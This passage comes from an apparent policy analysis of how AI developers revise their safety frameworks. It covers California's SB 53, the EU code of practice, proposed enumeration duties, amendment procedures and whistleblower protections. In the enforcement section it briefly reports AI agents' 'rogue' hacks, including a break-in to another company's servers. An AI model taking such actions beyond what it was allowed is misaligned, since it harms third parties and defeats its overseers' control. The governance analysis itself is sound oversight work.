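A proper test would need an independent measure of conduct. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a possible model, scored sixteen companies on how they had implemented eight commitments from 2023. It found that early signatories and members of the Frontier Model Forum tended to do better. But those commitments differ from the ones in safety frameworks, and only five of the sixteen companies are among the seven that have published more than one labelled version of a framework.

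These signs were drawn from past revisions, so they need to be tested on new ones. Researchers would have to record which signs appear in each new revision, including revisions that show none, before they know how the company behaves. They would also need to decide in advance what counts as a broken commitment, because companies dispute most alleged breaches. With so few developers, collecting enough cases to tell a useful sign from a coincidence could take years.

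## Rules that make quiet weakening harder

Lawmakers and companies don't need to wait for that evidence before changing how developers revise their frameworks. The laws passed so far mostly require disclosure, so a developer can weaken a commitment as long as it gives a reason. Stricter rules would let someone outside management refuse or delay a change, but a developer that can't easily correct a bad rule may look for quieter ways to avoid it.

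### What the law requires when a framework changes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If a developer makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

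The law does not define "material modification" or restrict what a developer may change, so a company can repeal an inconvenient rule instead of breaking it. The explanation can also come too late to matter. Anthropic published its May 2025 change to the insider rule eight days before the security standard took effect. A company that used all 30 days the law allows could have explained the same change 22 days after the standard took effect.

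The European Union's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, sets a shorter deadline. The table compares the Californian and European rules as Zhu reports them. The AI Office is the EU body that receives the updates.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer provides | New version and a justification | New version and a changelog stating how and why it changed |
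| Deadline | 30 days, to the public | Five business days, to the AI Office |
| Routine review | At least once a year | At least every twelve months |
| List of every changed commitment | Not required | Not required |

New York has also passed a law, the RAISE Act, and so has Illinois. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. If the laws share definitions, they could make conversion harder, for the reason Capoccia gave about West Germany. Under SB 53, for example, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, so a preview for ten thousand paying customers would count. But the definition applies only to the duties in the law, so a developer can still use the word differently in its own framework.

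Disclosure rules make it harder for a company to delete a clause or add an exception unnoticed. They may also encourage companies to reinterpret their commitments, because reading an old word in a new way leaves the text unchanged and may not require any justification.

There is no sign yet that the Californian rule has made revisions easier to follow. In Zhu's figures, the strict rate of silent changes rose from 60% to 67% after the law took effect, and the lenient rate rose from 23% to 35%. The eight revisions since then are too few to judge the law, and it may not apply to all of them. Anthropic has designated a different document as its legal framework, and Naver is a South Korean company that may fall outside the law. Excluding those two companies, the strict rate after the law took effect is 66%.

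### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have fined any developer over a revision. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and the company told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. In late September Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in. His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

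California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from his office, alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that Bonta also called the company a public nuisance. These allegations concern OpenAI's conduct and its statements about safety, not how it revised its framework.

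The case may still show how hard it is to check a developer from outside. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, its own blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If that is true, even a state that can legally demand documents struggled to get them.

Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in itself. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. The law treats a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which a break-in to another company's servers rarely does.

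The penalty is also small for the largest companies. An analysis for the California Legislature records that late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $17 billion. A finding that a company broke its own safety rules would probably hurt it more by damaging its reputation than through the fine.

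### A list of every change

Zhu proposes an "enumeration duty". A developer would have to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it made the commitment stricter or looser, in a form that readers could check against the text.

Microsoft's changelog shows what an enumeration duty would add. The company said only that it was aligning its update cadence with "regulatory obligations". Under the duty, it would also have had to write that it was halving how often it planned to discuss improvements to its framework. Readers might then have asked why it needed to change anything. California and the EU both require a review at least once a year but allow a company to hold one every six months, so the legal minimum seems to have given Microsoft a reason to do less.

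A redline can reveal changes that a developer's changelog omits. Anthropic's redline of version 3.1 of its policy against version 3.0 marked 15 passages. Six were editorial, and the other nine produced five material changes. One of the five appeared in neither the changelog nor the version history. It changed which models Anthropic compares an internal model with when deciding whether a Risk Report must cover the internal model.

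Redlines are less useful for a large rewrite like version 3.0, because they would have marked most of the document. A list of the material changes would have helped more. At 50 words for each of the 86 changes, it would have run to 4,300 words, less than a third of what Anthropic published about the revision.

The company would still decide which changes were material, and Zhu warns that it could comply only in form, for example by marking every edit without saying which ones matter. A regulator could discourage this by checking a sample. The EU's AI Office already receives every update from the companies that signed the code, so it could compare versions and count the changes the companies left out.

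An enumeration duty would expose layering, deletion and relocation, but not conversion. To expose conversion, developers would have to publish how they interpret their commitments as well as how they edit them. SB 53 partly does this by requiring large developers to summarise the steps they took to fulfil their frameworks each time they deploy a new model. A dated log of interpretations would reveal more. If a company decided that a safeguard applied only to models that act alone for long periods, it would record that reading before the launch, and outsiders could object before the company relied on it again. The Federal Reserve's published orders gave critics a similar record of each step, but did not enable them to stop any.

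### Promises that move to a second document

Anthropic has kept its legal duties and its voluntary promises in separate documents since 19 December 2025, when it issued the first version of its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic promises to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update, which is slightly more than SB 53 requires. Zhu reproduces the changelog, in which Anthropic describes three revisions in the framework's first seven months.

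| Version | Date | What Anthropic reported changing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2 March 2026 | Risk tiers in all four categories, including new tiers for harmful manipulation |
| 1.2 | 8 June 2026 | Thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical or biological weapons |
| 2 | 24 July 2026 | The automated AI research threshold again, to match version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy |

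Anthropic gives reasons for these changes, such as "evolving threat models", but does not say whether any threshold became easier or harder to reach. Readers could normally check by comparing versions, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts.

Anthropic narrowed the AI research threshold in its voluntary policy on 8 July and changed the legally binding document to match 16 days later, which suggests that legal force did little to protect the threshold. A binding document can protect a commitment if it is harder to amend than the voluntary policy, but SB 53 leaves both almost equally easy to change.

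The simplest remedy is to require developers to keep every version of their safety commitments at a permanent public address. SB 53 requires them to retain redacted material for five years, but not to leave old versions online. A second remedy is to require a notice when a duty moves to another document, naming that document and showing the old and new wording. Companies seldom disclose such moves voluntarily. On the strict reading, they left six of eight unmentioned in revisions that they published with an account of the changes.

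SB 53 also partly covers the voluntary document, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company might violate this ban by advertising a voluntary safeguard it had never built, but would not violate it by openly withdrawing the safeguard, so the ban helps more against decoupling than against revision. The ban could also lead cautious lawyers to remove specific promises from voluntary policies.

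### Who must agree, and when a change takes effect

Rules about the amendment process can do more than disclosure, because they can stop a change or slow it down.

| Rule | Weakening it makes harder | Where the weakening may go instead |
|---|---|---|
| An independent body must consent | Deleting or softening the text | Reinterpretation, or neglect of old tests |
| Public notice before a change takes effect | Changes made just before a launch | Broad exceptions drafted well in advance |
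| No loosening for a model already under evaluation | Rewriting a test that a model is failing | A late start to formal evaluation |
| Exceptions expire unless someone renews them | Exceptions that outlast their reason | Routine renewal |

There is little direct evidence on how these rules would work at an AI developer. Anthropic comes closest to having a notice rule, since it promises to publish each new version of its safety policy before it takes effect, but it has not promised a minimum interval between the two. The banking and shuttle cases give some guidance on what to avoid.

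Veto-point theory predicts that if a body can block only changes to a policy's wording, the policy will be weakened through interpretation instead. The body should therefore also have to approve new readings of important terms and any use of an exception. Anthropic already does this in a narrow form, since its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals. The board only has to consult the Trust about the policy's text, however.

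Notice gives critics time to respond, but not equal means to do so. Most of the comments on the Federal Reserve's 1996 proposal came from banks and their trade groups. A developer might likewise hear mostly from customers who want the new model. Notice would offer much protection only if someone with no stake in the release assessed the comments.

A ban on loosening the rules during an evaluation could become permanent. If evaluations take 30 days and a company starts a new one every 30 days, some model is always under evaluation. A better policy would let the company change the rules at any time but apply looser ones only to models whose evaluation has not yet begun.

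Exceptions to a safeguard should expire unless someone renews them. If the safeguard itself expired this way, a company could weaken its policy by doing nothing. But renewal can become a formality, as when one NASA manager waived the O-ring launch constraint for six flights in a row. Each renewal should therefore require evidence gathered since the last one and approval from someone who is not responsible for the launch.

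Expiry dates on tests could help against drift too. After the date, a pass would not count as evidence that a model was safe until staff showed that the test still measured the danger. An obsolete test would then delay releases instead of letting them through, which would give the company a strong reason to replace it.

SB 53 contains a weaker safeguard against drift in the law itself. Developers may learn to build dangerous models with less than 10²⁶ operations, and such models would fall outside the law's definition. By January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. The legislature can ignore the advice, whereas Social Security's inflation formula raises pensions without a vote.

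### Outside reviewers and protected staff

A company can neglect a commitment without amending it, and no rule about amendments can be used to detect that. Someone independent has to see what staff actually do.

Most frameworks promise little of this. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve developers 0% for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also 0%. Governance is where the companies could most easily improve by copying one another. A developer that adopted the best existing practice on every governance criterion would score 75%, against a median of 20%, the widest gap in any of the four groups of criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still under development.

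An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the delay was meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law has no such requirement. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, argues that enforcement will therefore depend on press reports, tips from staff and the attorney general's suspicions.

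Anthropic has a third party check each year whether it has kept its main procedural commitments, according to GovAI. The company argues that broader outside review is not yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. GovAI replies that Anthropic could help create them by committing to use them, which would show demand.

Reviewers also need to be independent. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators who can get access without the developer's cooperation, are funded by someone else and can publish what they find. Their model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the aviation regulator and publishes its findings in full. Independence is harder to arrange in AI because so few people have the expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists contributors who have since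 moved to Anthropic, to OpenAI and to the state office that receives incident reports under the law.

Barkett and colleagues recommend that AI companies give safety staff the power to delay a release and have them report to managers who are not responsible for release dates. Managers would also have to answer safety objections in writing. This would have helped at NASA, where engineers' warnings about the O-rings lost detail as they moved up the hierarchy. But Barkett and colleagues doubt that new rules alone would be enough, because normalization of deviance can happen even when everyone follows the rules.

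SB 53 also bars developers from punishing some employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that the developer has broken the law. A developer that ignores its own framework is breaking the law, so a safety tester who sees colleagues skip an evaluation the framework requires can report it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly progress updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with directors every quarter.

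The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and removed contractors. An engineer on a product team who noticed the same skipped test would have to rely on California's older, general whistleblowing law.

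Protected reporting is most useful against decoupling and secret reinterpretation, and less useful against lawful amendments. If executives loosen a rule before a launch and publish a justification on time, an employee has no violation to report, although the law also protects reports of a specific and substantial danger to the public.

### The objection to rigid rules

Every rule that makes it harder to weaken commitments can also make it harder to correct them honestly. Designers have to consider three side effects in particular: drift, vague drafting and reluctance to declare that a model has crossed a threshold.

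Drift occurs when approval is so slow that staff keep a bad test rather than go through the process of changing it. Companies that can be punished for breaking their own rules also have a reason to write vague ones, which are harder to break. Under SB 53, developers must describe how they "approach" ten subjects, which leaves plenty of room for vagueness. Ziosi lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. The state could reduce the problem by setting minimum content, such as a named decision-maker and a stated consequence for each threshold.

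A company's reluctance to declare that a threshold has been crossed may be the most dangerous of these effects, because it deprives everyone of information. Karnofsky made this argument against automatic penalties. An exception for rivals' behaviour does not solve the problem because, as GovAI points out, a company that wanted to use it would have an incentive to argue that its own model added little danger.

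These are good arguments against making all changes equally difficult, but weaker ones against making rules slower to loosen than to tighten. The procedure below is a new, untried proposal, and its time limits are only illustrative.

| Proposed revision | Who approves it | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | Chief executive | Immediately |
| Looser, or looser in one respect and stricter in another | Independent body | After 60 days' public notice, and only for models whose evaluation has not begun |
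| Urgent correction of a faulty rule | Independent body | Immediately, but it lapses after 90 days unless approved again |

If a test keeps failing harmless models, the company could have a correction approved at once, then use the 90 days to gather evidence for a permanent change. Because it would not have to keep the bad test, it would have little reason to let the rule drift.

Under this procedure, Anthropic's insider change, published on 14 May 2025, could not have taken effect before 13 July. To launch on 22 May, Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard or persuade an independent body that the standard was faulty. If its argument about theft was correct, it might well have persuaded that body, and outsiders would have known that the body had examined the argument first.

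OpenAI's Astra shows the drawback of this rule. The company could have introduced safeguards for the Critical level immediately because they were stricter, but a new standard that allowed halted development to resume would have counted as a loosening. The halt would have lasted at least 60 days unless the independent body approved the new standard as an urgent correction. Some people would consider that delay the purpose of the rule, but OpenAI would have had good reason to object if a less careful rival had been weeks behind.

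The procedure depends on telling a loosening from a tightening. This seems feasible, since the AI models that recoded a sample of Zhu's data closely matched the final codes on the direction of change. About 18% of the changes to existing commitments both loosened and tightened them. The procedure treats those as loosening, which would sometimes delay a sensible exchange of one safeguard for another.

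A company might also hesitate to tighten a rule if it could not easily undo the change. It could adopt a new commitment on a six-month trial and withdraw it within that period by giving notice and a reason. Each commitment should get only one trial, since otherwise the company could keep all of them on trial forever.

Staff may be reluctant to declare that a threshold has been crossed because of what follows, and this problem needs a different remedy. Crossing a threshold could first lead to publication of the result and an outside review, with a pause only if the reviewers found the safeguards inadequate. Staff would then have less reason to deny a result, and the rule could still stop a release. The reviewers should also be able to declare a threshold crossed themselves.

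Competitor clauses can also be written so that they only raise standards. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable. GovAI praises this as support for a "race to the top" and hopes that other companies will copy it. The cost condition weakens the promise, but the clause doesn't let Anthropic weaken its safeguards to match a careless rival's.

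These procedures would not help if a company could repeal them first, so they would also have to apply to their own repeal. Removing the 60 days' notice, for example, would itself require 60 days' notice. A board could still disregard a procedure that was only an ordinary company policy. Putting it in the company's charter, a contract or law would make it harder to abandon, because the board could not act alone.
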